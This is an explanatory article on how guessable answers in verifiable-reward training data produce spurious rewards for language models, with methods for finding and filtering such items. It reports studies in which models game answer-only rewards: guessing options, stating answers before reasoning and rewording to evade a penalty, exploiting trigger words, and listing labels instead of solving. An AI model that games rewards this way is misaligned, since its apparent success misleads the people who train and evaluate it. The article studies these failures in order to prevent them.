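# Guessable answers in verifiable-reward training data: how they distort learning, and how to find, rewrite and score them

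## How verifiable rewards work and what makes an answer guessable

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The program compares the model's final answer with a stored reference, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the matching ones more probable. Neither people nor a model trained to imitate human preferences grades the attempts. *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open language models, introduced the name and used answer matching as a yes-or-no signal on mathematics problems. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) applied the method at large scale to mathematics, code, science and logic. Most open reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, now rely on RLVR, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies.

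The check is appealing mainly because it takes almost no compute. But a matching answer is weak evidence that the model solved the problem when there were only a few answers to choose from. A model that picks one of four letters at random is right a quarter of the time, and each correct guess earns the same reward as a correct derivation. Anyone building a training set for RLVR therefore has to consider how often a model could get each answer right without working it out.

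### One training step

An item is a problem and its reference answer. The model being trained, called the policy, defines a probability distribution over possible responses. At each training step, the algorithm draws some items and samples a group of complete responses, called rollouts, for each. DeepSeek-AI used 32 items per step and 16 rollouts per item. Because sampling is random, one rollout may set up the right equation while another may start from a misreading of the question.

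A program then extracts the final answer from each rollout. DeepSeek-AI made this easy by requiring the answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. For a multiple-choice item, the program compares only the chosen option with the correct one.

The raw reward says little about a rollout, since on an easy item every rollout earns it. So the algorithm compares each rollout with the rest of its group. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), computes a group-relative advantage for rollout *i* out of *G*:

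$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here *r* is the reward and std is the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 rollouts match the reference, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each matching rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If only one rollout matches, its advantage is +3.87. A rare match therefore gets a larger advantage than a common one, whether it came from sound reasoning or a guess.

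GRPO assigns this advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollout. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the rest, and a clip limits how much any one update can gain from changing a probability. The reasoning before a lucky answer is therefore reinforced with the same advantage as the answer. Some teams score a wrong answer −1 instead of 0, as *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does. This doesn't affect the advantage in this formula, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change.

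A group in which every rollout has the same reward teaches the model nothing, since all its advantages are zero. Yu and colleagues discard such groups and keep sampling until the batch is full of groups with mixed rewards. An item far beyond the model's ability should get zero reward on all sixteen rollouts and be dropped, but if the answer is easy to guess, a few rollouts will match it and the item stays in the batch.

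### What the answer check leaves out

The program never evaluates the reasoning. DeepSeek-AI deliberately rewarded final answers "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself", on the hypothesis that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit what the model discovers. They also avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, having found them prone to reward hacking, where a model collects the reward without doing the task. A check that ignores the reasoning can't penalise a good method its designer didn't think of, but it can't penalise a bad one either. *Gazal-R1* (2025) reports this as a significant limitation in training a medical model, because a rollout could reach the correct option letter through illogical or factually wrong reasoning and still pass.

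Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, set out the possibilities by splitting rollouts according to whether the reasoning is sound and whether the answer is right. Sound reasoning with a right answer earns its reward. Sound reasoning with a wrong answer usually comes from a slip in formatting or in following instructions, and Guo and colleagues are content for it to get nothing. Unsound reasoning with a wrong answer gets nothing too. That leaves unsound reasoning with a right answer, and the payment for it is a spurious reward. Its probability is

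$$\Pr(\text{spurious}) = \Pr(\text{right answer} \mid \text{unsound reasoning}) \times \Pr(\text{unsound reasoning})$$

Better training shrinks the factor on the right. The conditional probability depends heavily on how the question is posed, so a dataset builder can change it before training starts.

Spurious rewards go to blind guesses, but also to solutions that contain some mathematics and don't justify their answers. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four annotators read right-answer solutions from a small model (Qwen3-4B) trained on final answers alone. The annotators sorted the faults into six kinds. The most common, with 34 cases, was applying a transformation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Another 22 cases were numerical coincidences, such as cancelling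 the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In 21 cases the model tested a few values and declared a general rule, and in another 21 it stated the correct result after steps that didn't lead to it.

Which errors make a solution unsound is partly a matter of judgment. Mang and colleagues count a solution as faulty even when its error has no effect on the answer (15 cases), whereas the annotators in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) could disregard minor errors of that sort, so rates of unsound success from different studies are not directly comparable. Gupta and Joshi argue that a right answer from flawed steps is an error only if the designer wants valid reasoning, not just right final answers. It therefore counts as an error in a training set meant to teach reasoning.

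### Answer space, answer prior and guess rate

Three concepts describe how guessable an item is. The answer space is the set of answers that are plausible given the item's wording. The answer prior is how often each answer occurs as the reference across the whole data pool, which a model can learn and exploit. The guess rate, *g*, is the probability that a response which does not solve the problem still matches the reference answer.

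Write *w* for the solve rate, the probability that an attempt reaches the answer by sound reasoning. The pass rate, meaning the share of rollouts that earn the reward, is then

$$\text{pass rate} = w + (1-w)\,g$$

If a model solves an item one time in ten and otherwise guesses at random among four options, its pass rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25, or 32.5%, and more than two thirds of its rewards are spurious. If the chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 1,000, the same model has a pass rate of about 10.1%, and fewer than one reward in a hundred is spurious.

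If all candidate answers were equally likely, the guess rate would be one over their number: 1/2 for yes/no, 1/4 for four options, and 1/10 for ten. Problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition often used to test models, have integer answers from 0 to 999, so their guess rate would be 1/1,000. If a model cannot solve an item and guesses at random in a group of 16 rollouts, the chance that at least one matches is 99% with four options, 81% with ten, and 1.6% with an integer from 0 to 999.

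In practice the guess rate is rarely one over *n*. Guo and colleagues model it for multiple choice as a mixture:

$$g = (1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of options, λ is the weight of purely random guessing, and *s* is the model's tendency to prefer the correct option despite flawed reasoning. Weak distractors (wrong options that are easy to dismiss) raise *s*. With four options, λ = 0.5 and *s* = 0.7, the guess rate is 47.5%, nearly double the 25% expected from pure chance. If the distractors match mistakes the model tends to make, *s* may fall to 0.1, which lowers the guess rate to 17.5%. The guess rate can therefore be above or below 1/*n*, though it is likely to be above when the options are carelessly written.

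Items without options have a similar problem, because their answers are not spread evenly and small integers are common. Mang and colleagues list ten randomly chosen AIME answers from 2024. Four are below 100, where an even spread would put one. Ten answers are too few to prove much, but a training pool with the same skew would reward a model for favouring small numbers when it cannot solve a problem.

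The wording of a question narrows the possible answers further. A probability can't be above 1, and a count of people can't be a fraction. Mang and colleagues tested how much a model can get from the question alone by making Qwen3-4B answer without reasoning and collecting its 64 most probable answers. Across four mathematics benchmarks, these included the correct answer for between 33% and 73% of problems. By comparison, 64 different random guesses at an integer from 0 to 999 would include the correct one 6.4% of the time. For an AIME problem whose answer is 809, the model's candidates included 807, 808 and 810, along with several numbers outside the permitted range.

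These percentages are not guess rates, because it is much easier to include the correct answer among 64 candidates than to give it as a single answer. Mang and colleagues also doubt that guessing explains them, since the rates were about as high on OlympiadBench, whose answers include functions and algebraic expressions and should be much harder to guess. They suspect that the model memorised some of the answers from its pretraining text, but concede that their evidence is only correlational. Recalled answers and lucky guesses both count towards *g*, because both match the reference without a solution. The remedy depends on the cause, though, since enlarging the answer space doesn't stop the model from recalling an answer it already knows.

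### One problem in four formats

Yu and colleagues give an example problem that shows how much the format contributes. The task is to find the smallest possible value of x, where x and y are real numbers satisfying x² + y² − 22x − 16y + 113 = 0. Completing the squares gives (x − 11)² + (y − 8)² = 72, a circle with centre (11, 8) and radius 6√2, so the smallest x is 11 − 6√2, or about 2.5.

A response could do only the easiest part, halving 22 to find that the centre is at x = 11. The answer must then be 11 minus the radius, but instead of computing the radius, the response picks one at random of the form m√n, with m from 1 to 6 and n from 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 10. This gives 36 equally likely radii. The range is arbitrary, but it allows a comparison of the same half-finished work across formats.

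| Format | Question | Reference | Blind guess | Guess from the centre alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Is the smallest possible x positive? | Yes | 1/2 | 27/36 = 75% |
| Four options | Is the smallest possible x equal to 11 − 6√2, 11 + 6√2, 8 − 6√2 or 11? | 11 − 6√2 | 1/4 | 100% |
| Integer | The smallest x has the form k − m√n. What is k + m + n? | 19 | 1/1,000, if 0 to 999 were equally likely | 5/36 ≈ 14% |
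| Expression | What is the smallest possible x? | 11 − 6√2 | Close to 0 | 1/36 ≈ 3% |

The multiple-choice version does worst because only one option has the form "11 minus something", so it can be picked without finding the radius. If the wrong options were 11 − 2√6, 11 − √113 and 11 − √185, each the result of a plausible mistake, knowing the centre would eliminate none of them and the guess rate would return to 1/4. The yes/no version can't be fixed this way, because it has only two possible answers and most of the 36 radii lead to the right one.

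Yu and colleagues rewrote the problem to have an integer answer because programs compare integers reliably, while a checker may fail to recognise equivalent forms of an expression. But adding the coefficients loses information. Five of the 36 radii (6√2, 5√3, 3√5, 2√6 and √7) give 19, the most common total, so the chance of guessing correctly is five times that of the plain expression and about 140 times the nominal 1/1,000. A correct solution can also earn a reward of 0. The rewritten question asks only for integers k, m and n, so a model that leaves the radius as √72 answers 11 + 1 + 72 = 84.

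Yu and colleagues incorrectly give the original answer as 11 − 2√6. Its coefficients add up to 19, as do those of the correct answer, so the integer reference happens to be right, and a rollout that makes the same mistake earns the full reward. In the expression format, every correct solution would have been rejected for not matching the faulty reference.

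## What rewarded guesses do to learning

When a model meets a problem it usually can't solve, it can try to work it out or guess a likely answer, and the answer check rewards either approach if the answer is correct. Training strengthens whichever approach earns the reward more often. A calculation with just these two approaches shows which one training favors and what share of rewards goes to guesses.

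### Working or guessing

Suppose the policy tries to work out an item with probability *p* and otherwise guesses straight away. Its expected reward is

$$R = p\,R_{\text{work}} + (1-p)\,R_{\text{guess}}$$

Training adjusts *p* through its logit, θ = log(p/(1−p)), a number that can take any value and maps back to a probability between 0 and 1. Since dp/dθ = p(1−p), the gradient on the logit is

$$\frac{dR}{d\theta} = p(1-p)\,(R_{\text{work}} - R_{\text{guess}})$$

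The gap in brackets sets the direction of learning, and p(1−p) sets the speed. That factor is 0.25 when the policy is evenly split and about 0.01 when it guesses 99 times in 100, so a policy that has drifted into guessing returns to working slowly, even if the rewards now favour work. At that rate of guessing, 85% of groups of 16 rollouts would contain no worked attempt.

Guessing earns an average reward of *g*. The average reward for working through the problem depends on what failed attempts earn. If they earn nothing, because the response runs out of tokens or confidently reaches a wrong option, then working earns the solve rate, *w*, and the gap is *w* − *g*. For a hard item with four options, where *w* = 0.10 and *g* = 0.25, the gap is −0.15, and training pushes the policy towards guessing for as long as the solve rate is below the guess rate. Distractors built from common mistakes don't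 remove this push, because failed attempts that reach those options earn nothing.

If every failed attempt ends in a guess instead, work earns w + (1−w)g and the gap is

$$w + (1-w)g - g = w(1-g)$$

This gap is always positive, so working never earns less expected reward than guessing. But with four options and w = 0.10 the gap is only 0.075, and real policies fall somewhere between the two cases. For this item, working and guessing earn the same expected reward when two thirds of the failed attempts end in a guess.

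Working also makes responses longer, so a penalty of 0.08 on longer responses would reverse a gap of 0.075. A token limit can do the same. If a fraction τ of worked attempts hit the limit and score 0, whether or not they were on course to be correct, working earns (1−τ)(w + (1−w)g). With four options, guessing becomes the better strategy once the limit cuts off more than 23% of worked attempts.

| Answer format, w = 0.10 | Guess rate | Gap if failed work earns nothing | Gap if failed work ends in a guess | Cut-off rate at which guessing wins |
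|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 0.5 | −0.40 | +0.050 | 9% |
| Four options | 0.25 | −0.15 | +0.075 | 23% |
| Ten options | 0.1 | 0 | +0.090 | 47% |
| Integer, 0 to 999 equally likely | 0.001 | +0.099 | +0.0999 | 99% |

GRPO widens the difference between formats because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For a policy at p = 0.5 whose failed attempts all end in guesses, the gap after division is about 0.17 with four options and 0.45 with an integer answer. The push towards working is therefore 2.7 times as strong when the same problem has an answer that is difficult to guess.

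The two-strategy calculation treats each item separately and holds *w* and *g* fixed. In a real run, the solve rate changes, and a habit that training strengthens on one item carries over to others because the same network answers them all. This spillover is the main reason to worry about a few guessable items in a large pool, but the calculation doesn't estimate its size.

### How many rewards go to guesses

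Even when the gap favours work, much of the reward may go to responses that didn't solve anything. If every failed attempt ends in a guess, the share of rewards that come from guesses is

$$\frac{(1-w)\,g}{w + (1-w)\,g}$$

At w = 0.10 with four options, a group of 16 rollouts earns 5.2 rewards on average, 1.6 for solutions and 3.6 for guesses. The table shows how this split varies with the solve rate and the format.

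| Solve rate | Yes/no | Four options | Ten options | Integer, g = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98% | 96% | 91% | 9% |
| 0.10 | 82% | 69% | 47% | 0.9% |
| 0.50 | 33% | 20% | 9% | 0.1% |

The share of rewards that come from guessing depends as much on the solve rate as on the answer format. Once a model solves half its four-option items, four in five of its rewards come from solving the item, and guessing is mostly no longer a problem. But builders deliberately choose hard items, because an item that every rollout solves produces no gradient. Removing the easy items without removing the guessable ones therefore raises the share of spurious rewards from the remaining items.

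### Random errors and errors a policy can learn to trigger

The harm spurious rewards do depends on whether the policy can cause them, as well as on how common they are. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is truly correct. A systematic error also depends on the question or other features of the response, so a policy can learn to trigger or avoid it.

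Random errors are easy to analyse. Let r* be 1 for a response that solves the item and 0 otherwise. Suppose the checker pays a random fraction ρ₀ of failures and rejects a random fraction ρ₁ of solutions. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show that the expected reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = (1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,r^* + \rho_0$$

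GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the constant ρ₀ and leaves the true reward, scaled down. For guessing, ρ₀ is *g* and ρ₁ is 0, apart from formatting failures, so the scale factor is 1 − g, as in w(1−g). On this account, guessing shrinks the useful signal by a quarter with four options and by half with yes/no questions.

Uniform guessing is a random error only if every failed attempt ends in a guess with the same chance of success. If failed work earns nothing, the spurious reward depends on whether the response gives up on the problem and chooses an answer. The error is then systematic, and the policy can trigger it by guessing. This is why the gap w − g can be negative, while the random-error formula never changes the direction of learning.

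A policy can also learn to answer every item by elimination. If it dismisses two weak options and guesses between the other two, it is right half the time. This is less clearly an error than guessing blindly, because ruling out a wrong diagnosis can take medical knowledge.

Exploiting a skewed answer distribution is the simplest kind of systematic guessing, because it requires no knowledge of the problem. If the correct option is A for 40% of a pool, a policy that always answers A raises its guess rate from 0.25 to 0.40. At w = 0.10, the gap when failed work gets no reward widens from −0.15 to −0.30, and guesses account for 78% of the rewards even if the policy attempts every problem and guesses only after failing. The guess rate also rises during training as the policy learns the skew, so measuring it before training would understate it.

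### What experiments on faulty rewards found

Models can learn fairly well despite random reward errors. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards of 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% without the flips. Flipping 40% at random leaves a scale factor of 0.2, far lower than the 0.75 that four-option guessing leaves, so on this evidence random guesses should slow a run without ruining it.

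There are two reasons to be less reassured. First, Lv and colleagues flipped all the rewards for a question together, whereas independent guesses succeed or fail one rollout at a time. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cover, flipping rewards for whole groups at rates up to 15% lowered scores by less than 2 points, but flipping them for only 10% of individual responses lowered scores by between 3.0 and 4.7 points. Second, guessing produces only undeserved rewards, which did more damage than wrongly withheld ones in code-generation runs with a scale factor of 0.3. The score was 20.8 with clean rewards, 16.0 when most errors were wrongly withheld rewards, and 14.6 when most were undeserved rewards.

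Systematically rewarding wrong answers can do far more harm than random reward errors. Egashira and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract chains of decimal numbers, a task whose answers can be checked exactly. Both started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with clean rewards. Randomly flipping the checker's verdicts only delayed learning. When the checker also accepted answers within a fixed relative error of the truth, nearly every wrong answer passed by about step 50, and accuracy stalled below the level reached with clean rewards.

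Paying any response that contained a chosen word had effects that depended on the word. With "Certainly", the models put the word at the front of mostly sound arithmetic, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3% by Gupta and Joshi's account. With "python", they wrote code-like text, invented an output and copied it as the answer, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean checker. To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a pattern *t*:

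$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here S_t is the set of responses that contain the pattern, and A* is the advantage each response would get from a perfect checker. They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. Phrases that were common at the start led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage disappeared without doing damage.

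Guessing fits this scheme well. A perfect checker would never reward a guess, so guessing has a negative conditional advantage in any group that contains a real solution, and models guess often from the start. But a planted word is rewarded every time, like a guess with g = 1, while a real guess is rewarded less often. Gupta and Joshi note that the models did not exploit a trigger that fired only half the time. The "python" collapse is therefore better read as a worst case than as a prediction for multiple choice.

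Egashira and colleagues halved the band of accepted wrong answers by keeping only those on one side of the truth. The checker made fewer errors at the start, but training went worse, especially for OLMo3-7B. A pool with a low average guess rate and a consistent skew in its answers might likewise do more damage than you would expect from the average. The researchers also found that using the exact checker on one step in ten was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing collapse required using it on one step in two. Unguessable items might protect a mixed pool in a similar way, though the experiment alternated checkers on a single task and didn't mix kinds of item.

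Gupta and Joshi also describe a case closer to guessing, from work by Helff and colleagues on logic puzzles. The models were supposed to find a rule that sorts examples into classes, but the checker tested only the class labels. Trained models learned to list labels instead of finding the rule, and one did this on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. The reward and the models' real performance began to diverge around step 250.

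### What model builders report

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains the most direct statement that guessable items harm a large model. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, and Reflection AI drew its mathematics and science items from a collection of more than a million. The company removed questions whose answers a model could guess because, it says, they teach the model to guess in its chain of thought instead of deriving the answer. It adds that this slows the growth in reasoning length because "the model degenerates to a guess-based policy".

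The reasoning matches the negative gap, w − g, and the pressure would have been strong here, because Reflection AI also removed questions that the starting model often solved with little thinking. But Reflection AI reports no ablation (a comparison run with the guessable items left in). Beam's scores kept rising as the company added training compute, but several filters were in place at once, so the rise can't be credited to any one of them. The claim is therefore an informed judgment from a team that had seen many runs, rather than a measured result.

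Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) saw reasoning get shorter in *Med-RLVR*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model, on 10,178 medical licensing exam questions with more than four options each, including "None of the above". A correct letter scored 1, a wrong one 0, and a badly formatted response −1. They used Proximal Policy Optimization, an older relative of GRPO that learns to predict rewards instead of comparing rollouts within a group.

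After learning the format, the model began to reason concisely. It then entered a stage that Zhang and colleagues call "Direct Answer Hacker", in which it named the answer at the start of its thinking, sometimes added a justification, and wrote much less. Later it moved its step-by-step reasoning outside the thinking section. Finally it put the reasoning back in a shorter form, though on some questions it still named the answer early. Zhang and colleagues tried to penalise early answers, but the model switched to other wordings that revealed the answer. Deducting points for wrong answers lowered accuracy slightly and made early answers more common. Qwen2.5-7B behaved similarly.

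Zhang and colleagues suggest that listing the options narrows the answer space enough for the model to find a shortcut, and they note that nobody had observed this stage in mathematics or code. Guo and colleagues likewise found shorter responses when distractors were weak. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the reasoning may be short overall because the exam questions need less of it. Med-RLVR did not include a version of the same questions without options, so its results can't separate the two explanations.

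Whatever the options did to its reasoning, the model still learned something that carried over to new questions. On 818 health questions from a different benchmark, it scored about 8 points higher than a model fine-tuned to give the answers directly, although the two were level on the original exam.

### Reasoning that plays no part in the answer

Models also produce short reasoning, or reasoning that doesn't affect the answer, on tasks where the answers are hard to guess, so guessable items can't be the whole cause. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle and algorithm tasks, favoring tasks with many possible answers over binary ones. They cut each chain of thought short at successive points and checked whether the model's probability for its final answer changed. If it barely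 changed, the answer was already fixed before the reasoning. They also deleted the answer from each chain of thought and checked whether a stronger model reached the same result with the chain of thought alone as it did with the question too.

The influence of the reasoning on the answer fell during training in 19 of the 40 tasks, and in 18 it ended close to zero. In 17 tasks, the reasoning text became less sufficient for the outside model to work out the answer. Accuracy often rose anyway. On tasks where the reasoning ended low on both measures, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well, scoring 5 points higher on average. On the remaining tasks, reasoning added 18 points.

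In the two-strategy calculation, then, a direct answer doesn't have to stay a blind guess, because training can improve it until it beats working through the problem. On such tasks written reasoning may be unnecessary, and removing easily guessed answers wouldn't restore it. A small set of worked examples helped more. Fine-tuning on 64 or more expert solutions before reinforcement learning raised both measures on eight of the worst tasks. With larger sets of examples, final accuracy also rose from about 0.3 to between 0.5 and 0.63.

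### Evidence that sound reasoning still wins

Against all this stands a result that answer-only rewards favour sound reasoning on average. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, start from two rates. Let α be the chance that a response with sound reasoning has the right answer, and β the chance for a response with unsound reasoning. If a fraction *q* of rollouts reason soundly and the group is large, the expected GRPO advantages are

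$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-q)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{-q(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as α exceeds β, sound reasoning gains and unsound reasoning loses. Lucky guesses get a positive advantage, but unlucky ones outweigh them.

Guessable answers raise β, which weakens the push toward sound responses and away from unsound ones. When q = 0.10, α = 1 and β = 0.001, the average advantage is about +3.0 for sound responses and −0.33 for unsound ones. With four answer options, β rises to 0.25 and the averages become +1.4 and −0.16, so both pushes are roughly half as strong but keep their directions.

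The theorem is compatible with the negative gap for hard items. Consider a policy that works through the problem half the time and guesses otherwise. Work succeeds with probability w = 0.10 and earns nothing when it fails, while guesses succeed a quarter of the time. Sound responses make up 5% of the rollouts and always earn the reward. The other 95% earn it 13% of the time, so α is well above β and the theorem's condition holds, but worked attempts earn only 0.10 on average and guesses earn 0.25. The model can attempt sound reasoning but can't ensure it, and the update that strengthens the few successful attempts also weakens the many failed ones that began the same way. Wen and colleagues conclude that the share of sound responses must rise, which follows if training can separate successful attempts from failed ones, but that may not be possible early in training on hard items.

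Their training results support the optimistic reading for one kind of pool. They reran the DAPO recipe on Qwen2.5-32B, had a smaller reasoning model judge each chain of thought several times, and checked some of the hardest problems by hand. Among responses with right answers, the share with sound reasoning rose steadily throughout training on both easy and hard questions. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the trained model found more solutions that were fully sound than the base model did, even when each had up to 1,024 attempts.

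Those training questions all had integer answers, so we can infer little from the result about a pool full of four-option items, where β is much higher. Even with integer answers, the pass rate overstated how well the model reasoned. After 180 steps it was close to 100% on most of the easy questions, but a substantial fraction of the right answers still came with flawed reasoning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their condition can fail if a model's biases happen to produce right answers, in which case training would strengthen the wrong reasoning.

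### When rewards carry no information at all

When the model can never solve an item but can guess its answer, it earns rewards only by chance. With w = 0 and every failed attempt ending in a guess, the gap w(1−g) is zero, and the rewards favour no way of reasoning over another. Training on such rewards sometimes achieves something anyway, though one would expect it not to.

Gupta and Joshi trace the puzzle of why random rewards can help a model to an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. Other model families gained little or got worse. One explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, while Llama3.1-8B could do so for only 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this explanation with newly generated arithmetic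 problems, which the model couldn't have seen. Correct rewards gave steady improvement, random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers led to rapid collapse.

Contamination doesn't explain all the gains from random rewards, since *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found them on synthetic problems as well. The paper compared two versions of the open model OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its general pretraining and one from slightly later, after it had begun training on more task-focused text. In 16 paired runs, both versions learned from the same responses with the same random rewards. When the responses came from the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. When they came from the earlier version, the average gains were 0.6 and 4.5, although the later version's best run went from 13.5% to 80%.

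The input also mattered. When they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no run passed 23%. They infer that random updates can bring out an ability the model already has, if the prompt points towards it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) puts more weight on the mechanics of the update, arguing that with random rewards and clipping, training mainly changes how varied the model's responses are. Both accounts could be partly right. The wide spread between the mean and the best run helps to explain why other researchers called such training unstable.

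Rising accuracy after training on guessable items is therefore weak evidence that the rewards were good. If a builder trains on multiple-choice questions and a benchmark score goes up, the model might have improved even with random rewards. A capable model can also tolerate many spurious rewards, which may be why some pools with many guessable questions appear harmless. Gupta and Joshi recommend running a random-reward baseline, using more than one model family, and testing on benchmarks newer than the model.

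## Removing items by the form of question and answer

The simplest way to lower the guess rate of a pool is to remove the items whose form makes them easy to guess, because a program can recognise most of them from the text alone. It is best to do this before measuring difficulty, because a model will sometimes guess the answer to a four-option item it can't solve. The item's pass rate then makes it look moderately hard, so it gets through a filter meant to discard problems the model can't solve.

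Guessable forms distort the results of weak models most. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), a benchmark drawn from the Putnam undergraduate mathematics competition, has 262 original problems, 26 of which have only two possible answers. Almost every model tested scored higher with those 26 included. The difference was small for strong models, which solved the two-answer problems and the others at similar rates. The two-answer problems may simply be easier, but the pattern fits the earlier calculation, in which guesses make up a smaller share of rewards as the solve rate rises.

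### Finding the obvious forms

Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) describe the method in the most detail, in *Big-Math*. They collected 643,374 mathematics problems from public sources and aimed to keep only those with one checkable answer that a model couldn't easily guess. Cleaning each source separately left 463,426 problems. They then ran two detectors for each unwanted form. One was a regular expression, a text pattern that a program searches for. The other was a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, prompted to say whether the problem had that form.

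| Form | What the regular expression searches for | Items matched by either detector |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | A, B, C, D or 1, 2, 3, 4 in order | 117,018 |
| Multi-part | Numbered parts, such as (1) and (2), or I and II | 87,984 |
| Proof | "prove that" or "a proof" | 40,509 |
| Yes/no | Yes or no in the answer or solution; "is", "are", "do", "does" or "can" in the question's last line | 5,375 |
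| True/false | "true" or "false" in the answer or the solution's last line | 949 |

Some items match more than one row. Counting near-duplicates as well, the filters matched 233,907 items, about half of the pool.

These patterns can match the wrong problems. "Rectangle ABCD" contains the four option letters in order, so Albalak and colleagues delete such strings before searching for multiple-choice options. A word like "is" reliably signals a yes/no question only at the start of the question, since "What is the radius?" also contains it.

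They wrote the model's prompt for detecting multiple choice, starting with a few examples they had found by hand. In each round, they ran the prompt over the data, read 100 items the model had labelled multiple choice and 100 it had labelled open, and added the hardest mistakes to the prompt as new examples. After five to eight rounds, they estimated the classifier's recall, the share of unwanted items it finds, at over 98%. They favoured recall even if the filter also removed some good items.

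Reading 100 negatives is enough to improve a prompt but not to confirm 98% recall. Even if the last 100 contain no mistakes, the true rate of missed items could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. About 346,000 items in this pool passed the multiple-choice filters, so up to 10,000 multiple-choice items might remain, and recall could be as low as 92%. Confirming 98% recall would take reading about 430 negatives and finding no mistakes.

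For multiple choice, the regular expression matched nearly every item that either method matched. It matched 114,036 items, and the classifier matched 109,281, only 2,982 of which the expression had missed. The expression alone matched 7,737 items, and many of these are probably errors. In GSM8K, a set of school word problems with numerical answers, the expression matched 45 items and the classifier matched one. Albalak and colleagues think that rechecking the disagreements could restore thousands of problems.

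The classifier is needed to find proof items, because people ask for proofs in many ways. It found 11,007 that contained neither of the two phrases, while the expression alone found 96. For yes/no questions, the two detectors' results barely overlap. In the olympiad source, the expression matched 4,615 items and the classifier matched none, so either one of them failed there or the classifier never ran on that source. A builder should read a sample before deleting items based on either detector.

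The main problem with multi-part and proof items is checking the answers. A program that compares one answer with one reference can't give partial credit for two correct parts out of three, and it can't evaluate a written proof. Proof items can also be guessable, because the question states the conclusion to be proved. If a script has stored that conclusion as the reference, a model can earn the reward by copying it.

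### Guessable items that look open

One of the sample problems Albalak and colleagues print from their finished dataset asks for the sum 1/2! + 2/3! + … + n/(n+1)! and its limit as n grows. The stored answer is 1. The terms cancel in pairs, which leaves 1 − 1/(n+1)!, but a model can skip this work because 1 is an obvious guess for a limit. The problem passed every filter because it lists no options. It also asks for two things and has a reference answer for only one, which the multi-part filter missed.

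Reflection AI used a broader definition when it filtered the training pool for Beam. Besides yes/no and multiple-choice questions, it removed items whose wording or subject leaves few possible answers, items with a very common answer, items that a model can answer from memory, and items that give the answer away.

A question can list its candidate answers in a sentence instead of under letters. "Is the reaction endothermic, exothermic or neither?" has three possible answers, but a regular expression that looks for option labels will miss it. A multiple-choice item can also be close to a yes/no question. *Vero* (Sarch, Cai and colleagues, 2026), an open recipe for training models to reason about images, shows a training item that asks whether an obstacle is stopping a robot from reaching a drawer. The options are "Cannot be determined", "No", "Yes" and "Partially reachable". Despite the four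 options, the guess rate is probably closer to a half than a quarter. Sarch and colleagues discard whole datasets of yes/no questions to limit guessing, but this item remains as multiple choice.

Other items have few possible answers because of the quantity they ask for. Reflection AI's example is the rank of a matrix, which for a 4 × 4 matrix is a whole number from 0 to 4. Only the zero matrix has rank 0, and a question about it would be pointless, so in practice there are at most four candidates. The last digit of 7²⁰²⁶ looks like an ordinary integer answer, but powers of 7 end only in 7, 9, 3 or 1, so a model that knows this has a guess rate of 1/4. The probability of rolling a given total with two dice has only six possible values, from 1/36 to 6/36. Albalak and colleagues' prompt can't find such items because it checks whether the question provides options. Finding them would require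 a prompt that asks how many values the answer could take.

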